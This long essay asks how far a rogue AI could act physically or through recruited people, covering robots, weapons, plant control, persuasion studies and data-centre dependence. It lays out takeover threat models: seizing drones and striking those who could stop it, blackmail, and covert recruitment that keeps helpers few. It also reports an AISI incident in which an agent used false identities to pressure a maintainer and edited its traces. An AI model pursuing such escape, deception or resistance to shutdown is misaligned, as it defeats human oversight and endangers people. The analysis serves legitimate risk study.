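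Brooks then argues that robots cannot learn dexterity from the data their makers collect. AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of examples, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to record sounds and pictures, and which parts of them people need. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch. Several companies train their robots mostly on videos of people at work, which don't show how hard the fingers press.

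But robots may not need a human sense of touch, as the interviewer suggests to Cotra and Lee. Self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for their cameras' weaknesses, and a robot hand could likewise combine a pressure sensor with other instruments. Xiaomi has partly done this by using force sensors to help a robot sort flexible car panels, which can bend or catch on things. It claims a 90 percent success rate. This supports Brooks's view that touch matters, but it also suggests that companies can make progress without copying the human hand.

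The film of the numbed fingers also supports Cotra a little, because the woman did light the match. Her brain made up for much of the missing touch, although she was slow. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, which many robots cannot do.

Remote control can help test whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back, because a person takes over from the software. Tesla's robots served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently with people steering them from a distance, so their bodies were good enough for bartending but their software was not. If remote operators could do nearly everything a human worker does, the remaining problem would be the software, whereas if they failed at the same tasks as the software, the problem would be the body. Today's equipment doesn't allow a fair test, because operators feel little of what the robot touches and can hardly control individual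 fingers. That would take robot hands with good touch sensors and a way to pass the sensations to the operator. An MIT group has built a partial version, a glove that moves a robot hand and lets the wearer feel forces at the joints.

Recent progress in software supports Cotra's view. OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robots, has taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. But painting needs only a light, steady touch, and Gajewski's forecast assumes that robots will first learn to do short tasks reliably, which is the point in dispute.

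Lee also thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the machines around them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Dexterity might then matter less than price and endurance.

### A robot and a human body compared

A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day uses about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of energy, including during sleep. If they work eight hours a day, that is about 0.36 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. A robot that draws 500 watts and works 20 hours a day would use 10 kilowatt-hours, or 0.5 per hour of work, which is not very different from the person's hourly figure.

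People have a much larger advantage in storing energy. A kilogram of body fat holds about 9 kilowatt-hours, while a kilogram of good lithium battery holds about 0.25. A soldier can miss several meals and keep walking, but a robot with a four-hour battery has to stay near a charger or a supply of charged batteries. People who controlled the electricity could therefore stop most robots within a day without having to find them.

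The body also repairs itself, whereas a robot's broken wire stays broken until somebody replaces it. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants its robots' wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent every two seconds would reach that number after about 15 months of continuous work. Lee notes that a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of situations.

Robots have advantages when damage is severe. A technician can replace a robot's arm more fully than any surgeon can replace a person's. Some control software already adapts to a jammed motor or a missing limb. A new robot can start with its predecessor's skills, while raising a person to adulthood takes about 18 years.

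### Ten years of doubling

If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, annual output after n years is 10,000 × 2ⁿ.

| Years of doubling | Robots made that year | Total made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 630,000 |
| 7 | 1.28 million | 2.55 million |
| 10 | 10.24 million | 20.47 million |

Industry could plausibly make ten million robots a year, since carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Real output is also ahead of the example. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, and if that number doubled every year, it would pass 10 million in 2034.

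Most forecasters expect slower growth. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) cites a forecast of about 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, a doubling about every 16 months. The research firm IDC (2026) expects 510,000 in 2030. But such forecasts have recently been too low. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of Chinese companies' humanoid sales in 2026 from about 28,000 to 50,000.

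A short working life would do little to slow the growth in the number of robots. If every robot wore out after two years, about 15 million of the 20 million in the example would still be working, because most of them would be new. The short life would become a problem when output stopped growing, because factories would then have to replace half of all robots every year to keep the number steady.

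Breakdowns in between are a bigger problem. If each of 20 million robots needed two hours of repair a week, the work would require a million full-time technicians. Robots might eventually do the repairs themselves, but these would involve the fiddly, varied handling that robots are worst at.

Parts could also run short. An executive at the parts maker Schaeffler said in May 2026 that current methods could not produce hundreds of thousands of robots, according to the South Korean newspaper Money Today. He wants the industry to standardise gears and motors, as carmakers have done. Governments can also restrict supply. China makes most of the world's humanoids, and in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese models and their components on security grounds.

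Demand may be the hardest limit to overcome. UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, admits that its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker, and people must swap its hands between tasks (Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, also by Jacobs, quotes a McKinsey partner who says the robot accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deployment. Halving its price would therefore cut the total by only a tenth. Most of the other $80 pays for safety systems. Lee adds that a simpler robot bolted to the floor, with a person carrying boxes to it, can often do most of a job more cheaply. He remembers thinking six years ago that sidewalk delivery robots were about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, even though they worked well.

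### Vehicles and weapons

Travelling is much easier for software than handling objects. Epoch AI explains that a robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks in remote mines. Driverless taxis, delivery drones and underwater inspection robots also serve paying customers. An AI that gained control of such a fleet could block roads or cause crashes, but to keep the fleet running it would still need people to load cargo, change tyres and clear up after accidents.

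Some weapons rely on software more than others. A pilot flies some drones by video link all the way to the target. Other drones follow a target on their own for the last stretch after the pilot selects it, which helps when the enemy jams the radio signal. Ukrainian and Russian forces have used both kinds. By 2025 Ukraine had also used ground robots, generally under remote control, to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and fire machine guns.

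Some weapons can select targets themselves. The Phalanx, a gun that the American navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without an order. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area and dives at radar stations it detects. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish whether any had killed someone while in that mode.

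American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Defense Department's rule, updated in 2023, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This leaves room for a weapon that picks its own targets within limits they have set.

The need for human support is a stronger limit on what AI can do through machines. Soldiers charge an attack drone's batteries, attach its explosive and carry it to the front. Most such drones explode on impact, so a factory has to replace them. Large drones that return to base need even more help. In 2011 the American air force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock.

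A rogue AI that took over an army's drones could at first use only the ones that were already armed and charged. Those could do terrible damage on the first day, especially if the AI struck the people who might have stopped it. Its attacks would then weaken unless soldiers kept supplying it, either because it had deceived them or because they were on its side. The AI would be in a much stronger position if robots could load the weapons and work in the factories that make them.

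### Factories and power stations

Software most commonly acts on the physical world through industrial equipment. In a modern plant, small computers read temperatures and pressures from sensors and adjust valves, pumps and motors many times a second, while people supervise from a control room. Companies sometimes give AI this role. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling of some of its data centres, within limits set by its engineers, who could take back control at any time.

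An intruder who gets into a plant's control system can operate its switches, but running the plant also takes fuel, spare parts and someone who can find a leak. Suppose a power station has 1,000 parts that wear out, each lasting ten years on average. About 100 will fail in a typical year, or two a week. Software may detect that a pump is vibrating and start a spare one, but it can't fit a new bearing. Sensors fail too, so the software may be wrong about what is happening, and a worker who goes to look at the pump has information that isn't available in the control room.

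A cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015 shows the power and limits of such access. Intruders took over the controls of three distribution companies and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. The attackers could operate the switches remotely, but they couldn't stop the companies from sending staff to the substations to close them by hand, which restored power within hours.

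Sabotaging a power grid is much easier than running one. An intruder with a few minutes of control might overheat a furnace or damage a generator that takes months to replace. Plants guard against this with separate safety systems that shut equipment down when it leaves its safe range, and with valves that only a person can turn. These defences work best where owners have kept them independent of the main computers and still employ people who know how to use them. A plant that cut its staff to a handful because AI could run it would lose some of that protection.

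Even in a factory that has cut its staff, a rogue AI would need general-purpose robots or people to do the work the machines can't before it could use the factory for its own purposes. A welding arm that repeats one movement thousands of times a day cannot fetch steel or repair the arm beside it, whoever controls its software.

### How long will the human lead in bodies last?

Both camps agree that people's physical advantage over AI will shrink as people build more and better robots. Even Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's robots nor people. He calls the idea that humanoids will match human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with roughly human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not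 that machines could do all the work AI depends on within ten years.

The dispute over whether robots are held back more by their brains or their bodies also affects how much warning people would get. If bodies are the obstacle, people's physical advantage over robots will shrink slowly and publicly, as companies improve hands, build factories and sign contracts for parts. If brains are the obstacle, millions of clumsy robots could already be in homes and warehouses when a better control model arrives, and a software update could make them all useful or dangerous overnight. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that makers have good reasons to put the computer inside the robot, so that it keeps working if it loses its connection. A government that planned to stop rogue robots by switching off a data centre would then also have to plan for their batteries and chargers.

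## Could AI get people to act for it?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a rogue AI would not have to wait for better robots if people agreed to do physical tasks for it. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet isn't really trapped on its owner's servers. It could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

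Crime bosses show that someone can command others from a cell. But a jailed boss usually built his organisation before his arrest. His followers know him and know that other followers may hurt them if they talk. A rogue AI would have no such organisation unless it had built one while people still trusted it. Prisons can also cut a boss off from his followers, as Italy does by keeping some mafia leaders in near isolation. People could do the same to an AI by cutting its connections, but only if they knew where every copy was running. The copies of an AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which no jailed boss can do.

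People might help an AI because it paid, persuaded, deceived or threatened them, or because they were fond of it. Their motive affects what they will do. A courier who delivers a parcel for $25 may refuse to do anything illegal, while someone who loves an AI may take risks for it without pay.

### Money

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs that need a body. The company claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*. So far, though, people post most of the jobs. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, says most listings come from humans who run or use agents (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks from May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled as having a human requester and 72 as having an agent or bot, and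 those 72 came from only 20 account names.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) looked at 303 tasks on a hiring site in February and found that software had posted about a third of them, though a person may have been directing it. The site labelled all of those requesters as human, so workers could not tell whether a person or a machine was employing them. Pay was typically $25 per worker, and half the tasks drew at least 29 applications.

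Some workers will do a task without being told why. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. It gave no reason, and somebody did it. Others are harder to hire. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on the site for two days. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off.

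An AI can check on workers it never meets by asking for proof. Of the tasks YeckehZaare examined, 37 percent asked for a photo and 31 percent for evidence of the worker's identity. But these photos, along with payment records, would also help investigators find out later who did what. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer, so the police would normally have somebody to question. A rogue AI would have to invent or recruit such a backer.

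Money works less well for large projects. In a discussion with his readers on Understanding AI, Lee, the journalist who criticised the chess comparison, asks how an AI with a trillion dollars and as much labour as a million online workers would build an army. Local authorities would want to meet the head of the company before they let it build a large factory. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world could make small arms, but a global war would also require heavy equipment.

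One reader answered that he could earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit. He is right, and this is a serious objection to the view that AI can do no physical harm without robots. But it shows only that an AI could buy ordinary services, and Lee is asking about an army. Lee admits that a superintelligence might think of something he can't.

### Argument

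AI can change people's minds in conversation, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk by text with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward the AI's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

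Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts, or with claims that looked like facts, but this also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation and about 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 6 claims and 16 percent on average. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. They seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

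Larger models were also more persuasive, but ten times the training compute added only about 1.6 points. If that trend held, a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would gain about five points, far too little to let it control people's minds. Experiments on today's models can't rule out that a superintelligence would discover better methods.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues directly tested whether an AI can beat a skilled human persuader. We can learn little about this from opinion polls. The researchers work at Oxford, other universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, an AI or a human tried by text to change a participant's view of a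 British policy, and the researchers did not reveal which it was.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average change of opinion (points out of 100) |
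|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |

The researchers estimated that none of the 275 individual debaters and laypeople matched the average AI. The AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its lead might therefore shrink in a spoken conversation, where it couldn't deliver words as quickly.

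In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average. Those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the same comparison group, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

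Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained a month after a conversation with the model GPT-4o. In the 2026 preprint, the AI's effect on opinions dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI would probably have to keep talking to the people it had won over. It could do this cheaply, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations maintain the effect.

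People were also bad at noticing when the AI was wrong. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. But whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

### From a signature to a crime

AI seems to influence people's actions and opinions in different ways. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported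 the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. This suggests that a rogue AI would do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors in the other experiment gave away money they had just received. But someone who helped a rogue AI with a dangerous task could lose their job, their freedom or their life. Participants were also paid to sit through the conversation, while most people can ignore a message from a stranger. No ethical experiment could directly test whether an AI can talk people into serious crimes, so the evidence comes from much smaller requests than the ones people fear.

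A rough calculation shows why recruiting on a large scale is difficult. Suppose an AI asks a million people to join in something dangerous and one in 10,000 agrees. It gains 100 helpers, but if one in 1,000 of the 999,900 people who refused reports the request, the authorities receive about 1,000 reports, or ten for every helper. A cleverer AI would choose its recruits more carefully and approach fewer people, but it would still have to reveal something to each of them before it knew whether they would agree.

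Persuasion is more worrying when the AI only needs people to do nothing. Hinton fears that a superintelligence would talk the people in charge of its off switch out of using it. There might be only two or three of these people, and they would just have to hesitate, without breaking any law.

### Deception

A lie can get people to do things they would not do if they knew the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that, without trying to, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The example also shows that such a lie may achieve little, since the crowd could see that there was no parade.

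In July 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure a maintainer of a publicly used program into approving malicious code. The agent was taking part in a routine test of hacking skill, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those attempts, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempt to add malicious code was the worst case. The agent created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. When people challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

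AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters and given them open access to the internet, so the case is weak evidence of how often the public versions would do this. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, so it looked impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they could have solved it properly. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it lied because that seemed to be a way to complete the task.

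Experts draw different lessons from the case. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research studies scheming by AI, takes the behaviour more seriously. He says AI companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to get rid of it and still can't. Both may be right, because an agent that will lie to complete any hard task is dangerous whether or not it has plans of its own.

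The maintainer's refusal is only moderately good news for people. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that people's vigilance made the difference rather than any technical barrier. An agent that approached a hundred maintainers would probably find one who was less vigilant. But each attempt leaves traces. In this case, AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

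### Threats

One of Lee's readers suggests that an AI could break into someone's email and blackmail them into acting for it. A threat might work on someone with valuable access, such as a data centre engineer, whom the AI could neither bribe nor fool.

But a blackmailed helper has good reason to look for a way out. The engineer could confess to her employer, who would then know that somebody hostile was trying to get in. Employers can encourage this by promising leniency to staff who report blackmail early. Carrying out the threat would not help the AI much, because it would have no hold over her once it had published the secret. The AI would also have less to threaten people with than a jailed crime boss, who has men outside who can hurt them. An AI without helpers could do damage mainly through computers, for example by revealing secrets or stealing money. Threats would therefore become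 more useful to an AI as it gained power in other ways.

### Attachment

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares say the reaction surprised some of the company's researchers, and that OpenAI had wanted a model that flattered people a little less. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the model had not been trying to recruit supporters, and ask what a smart AI could do if it tried.

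Attachment can lead people to help an AI without expecting anything in return, which the other means cannot easily do. It might also make them easier to persuade. The participants in the experiments above were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say in the 2026 preprint that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An AI companion that someone has confided in for a year might therefore have more influence than the experiments suggest.

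Still, the users who wanted GPT-4o back complained openly to a company, as customers often do, and did nothing secret or dangerous. They were also loyal to a particular personality, which the company could change or remove. A developer could not do this to a rogue AI that had escaped, but the AI might have to explain to its admirers why it was hiding.

Some people will take part in an AI's plans out of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI agents that planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it, which shows that AI can gather people in one place by asking. But the request was harmless, and the guests could leave whenever they liked.

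### How many people can keep a secret?

Each person who helps an AI could also expose its plan, so the risk grows with the number of helpers. If each helper independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, exposure becomes more likely than not with 69 helpers, and 100 helpers would keep the secret about 37 percent of the time.

| Chance that each helper exposes the plan | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers |
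|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

A plan is harder to keep secret the longer it runs. If each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing it every month, the chance that even ten helpers keep it secret for a year is only about 30 percent (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30).

In reality the chances are not independent. People talk to each other, and two errands that look harmless separately may look suspicious together. A worker who posts about a strange job online may hear from others who did the same job in other cities. A helper who has never met her employer has little reason to stay loyal once she catches it in a lie. If one helper is in custody, her messages and payments could lead investigators to the rest. But a convincing cover story would protect the AI against all its helpers at once.

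A report doesn't always stop the plan, since somebody has to believe it and act on it. A police officer who hears that a man in Porto was paid €9 to walk in circles may reasonably do nothing. If only one report in ten led anyone to the plan, a 1 percent chance that each helper reports it would become a 0.1 percent chance of discovery per helper, and a plan with 100 helpers would stay secret about 90 percent of the time.

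### Helpers who don't know, and helpers who do

The usual answer to the arithmetic is that most helpers don't need to know whom they are working for or why. One of Lee's readers notes that workers in a large warehouse already follow a computer's instructions on what to pack. If a rogue AI took over the computer, they would have no plot to reveal. On a far larger scale, most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atom bomb, and the public learned of it only when the first one was dropped on Japan.

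However, the Manhattan Project had guards, censors and a government's authority to punish anyone who talked, and its secrets still leaked to the Soviet Union through Fuchs and others. Helpers who don't know the goal also can't improvise toward it, and they may stop if the job starts to look odd. The work most useful to a rogue AI, such as handling dangerous materials or entering guarded buildings, is the hardest to pass off as an ordinary errand. Somebody also has to put the pieces together at the end, and that person will probably see what they make.

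Some people would help knowingly. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, including trained scientists, released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. If one adult in a million were willing to help a rogue AI, there would be more than 5,000 such people in the world. The AI would still have to find them without alerting anyone else, and some apparent volunteers might be undercover police. Aum's members had lived and worshipped together for years, and an AI might not be able to inspire such devotion from a distance. Another of Lee's readers doubts that software could start such a movement, because belonging to a group is much of the appeal, but admits that the conspiracy theory QAnon could easily have begun with a bot.

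A rogue AI could reduce its risk of exposure most by needing fewer people. If it needed only the two laboratory assistants whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, and each had a 1 percent chance of exposing it, it would have about a 98 percent chance of staying hidden. The many people who run power stations and data centres would not have to know about it, because they would go to work anyway. But they could all stop once they learned what their work was supporting, so the AI would have to stay hidden for as long as it relied on them.

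## How long will AI need people to keep it running?

People keep AI running by working at power stations, data centres, chip factories and mines, mostly without thinking about AI. To see what AI systems would lose without these workers, suppose everyone died tonight and left the machines switched on.

### What would fail first

Without people to run the grid, the electricity would probably fail within about a day. A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use at every moment. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how Texas lost this balance in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand and froze power plants. The generators still running slowed down under the load before operators could disconnect enough customers. If the control rooms were empty, only automatic switches could respond.

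*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long North American power plants would keep running. Its writer, SDStaff Una, is a power engineer who answers readers' questions for the newspaper column The Straight Dope.

| Type of plant | If all the staff vanished suddenly | How long the fuel could last if some staff stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or over six months at reduced output |
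| Natural gas | 1–3 days | Little or no gas stored at most plants |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part breaks |

Without people, coal plants would stop first. At most of them, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers with roughly 8 to 24 hours' supply, and operators have to respond to an alarm every one to three hours on average. Plants that could run longer might fail too, because the grid links them to the others. In August 2003, a blackout shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain it. Una therefore expects most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours, except for a few places near hydroelectric dams.

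This estimate is informal and old. Coal supplied 51 percent of American electricity when Una wrote, and supplies much less now. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicts that fossil fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours, but gives no source. It estimates that most backup diesel generators would last no more than a day or two without someone to refuel them. A small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls might run for weeks or years, so an AI that had prepared one would have much more time.

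Cooling could fail even sooner, because a brief power cut can stop the pumps and chillers while batteries keep the computers running and producing heat. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes simulations by the engineering firm Cundall. In one, with no backup power for the pumps and no reserve of cold water, temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds. In another design, a large enough tank of cold water prevented this. The problem is growing because the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, and liquid-cooled systems heat up much faster than air-cooled ones when the flow stops (Data Center Dynamics, *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*).

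An outage at Microsoft's Sydney data centres in August 2023 shows how much can depend on a few technicians. A lightning strike 18 miles away disturbed the power supply, and 13 chillers failed to restart automatically. Technicians went to the roof to restart them by hand, but by the time they reached the last five, the water was too hot for those chillers to start. Two halls overheated, and staff had to shut down the remaining equipment there. Microsoft says its night team was too small to restart the chillers in time, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*.

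Microsoft later changed its explanation. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, it now thinks the same team could have prevented the shutdown by starting with the chillers that served the busiest halls. It has also changed the software so that the chillers should restart automatically. The case shows that AI depends on people on site, and that companies gradually remove that dependence by making changes after breakdowns.

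If the power and cooling somehow kept working, broken parts would still reduce the number of working machines over months and years. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites IBM's report that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and that the supplier had to repair much of it. If every failure permanently removed a machine, a cluster would lose between 22 and 46 percent of its machines in a year. That is a worst case, since some faults disappear after a restart. Operators can also keep spare machines. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with chip failures.

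AI chips would probably last for years. In his AI Impacts essay on how both sides could lose, Jeffrey Heninger estimates that they would last 5 to 7 years. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites an estimate by David Bader, a professor of data science, that about 9 percent of AI chips fail each year. At that rate, half would still work after a little over seven years.

Some chips have lasted longer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of the chips survived three years, and between about 60 and 90 percent survived six, depending on their position. Newer chips use more power and may wear out faster. Companies often replace chips long before they break, because new ones do more work for the same electricity, but an AI that couldn't get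 new ones could keep using the old ones.

Chip factories and mines could stand idle for years before the AI ran out of working chips, but the factories and mines would be by far the hardest part to replace. Heninger calls the supply chain for advanced chips one of the most complicated ever created. Its steps are spread around the world, each step depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

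### What self-sufficient AI would be

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes the term "self-sufficient" for AI that could overcome all these problems. Writing in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, industry and robots they rely on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

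To keep running without people, an AI would need the necessary machines in place as well as the ability to use them. Suppose that an AI could run a power station with robots, but companies still left the work to people. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and install the robots before the power failed. A self-sufficient AI population would also have to keep growing, so it would need new mines, factories and sources of energy. It would also have to deal with dangers such as solar storms and pollution from its own industry.

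Cotra uses this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and it is directly connected to human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us".

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the first step toward this "adequacy", the point at which machines can produce anything at all in an industry without people. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters make farmers far more productive, but without people to do farm work, the machines would stand still and output would fall to zero. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, since large teams of AI agents might slowly make some progress by themselves. AI production, which includes the chip factories and power plants, is much further away.

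### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

They disagree less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he doubts it would have enough good bodies by then, or the knowledge to run every industry.

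Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced workers have it but nobody has written it down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings that keep one machine from going wrong.

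Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects AI to take over AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need.

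Faster learning would not make the experiments much faster. A batch of advanced chips takes around three months to make, so 20 complete attempts in a row would take five years. An AI could test many steps separately and more quickly, but it would still benefit greatly from records made while experienced workers were alive. Cotra's first reply is therefore stronger than her second, but the first depends on how much companies record.

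Lee is unsure how hard chipmakers will try to replace their workers. He assumes that most routine tasks are already automated and that the remaining workers deal with machines that break down. Replacing them would save wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. The interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build factories in America. Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable and that companies will push for it.

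There is less money in automating many of the other jobs. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. These tasks are scattered around the world. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such tasks at around the same time, as language models did with writing code, holding conversations and answering history questions.

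The robots would also need repairs. Lee gives the example of a robot whose owner has to send it back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. Nobody would use such a robot for long if a person could do the job. He thinks human bodies may have a lasting advantage because they heal. Although aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, engineers cannot build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

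Commercial pressure seems likely to automate most of the work but much less likely to automate all of it. A factory that cuts its staff from 1,000 to 10 saves 99 percent of its wages, and replacing the last ten saves only another 1 percent. Cotra's definition requires somebody to replace those ten, and the last few workers at every mine, port and power line that the factory needs. This makes Lee's slower forecast more plausible if ordinary business decisions set the pace of automation. A rogue AI that wanted to do without people would have a reason to pay to replace the last workers, but it would first need control of the money and the factories.

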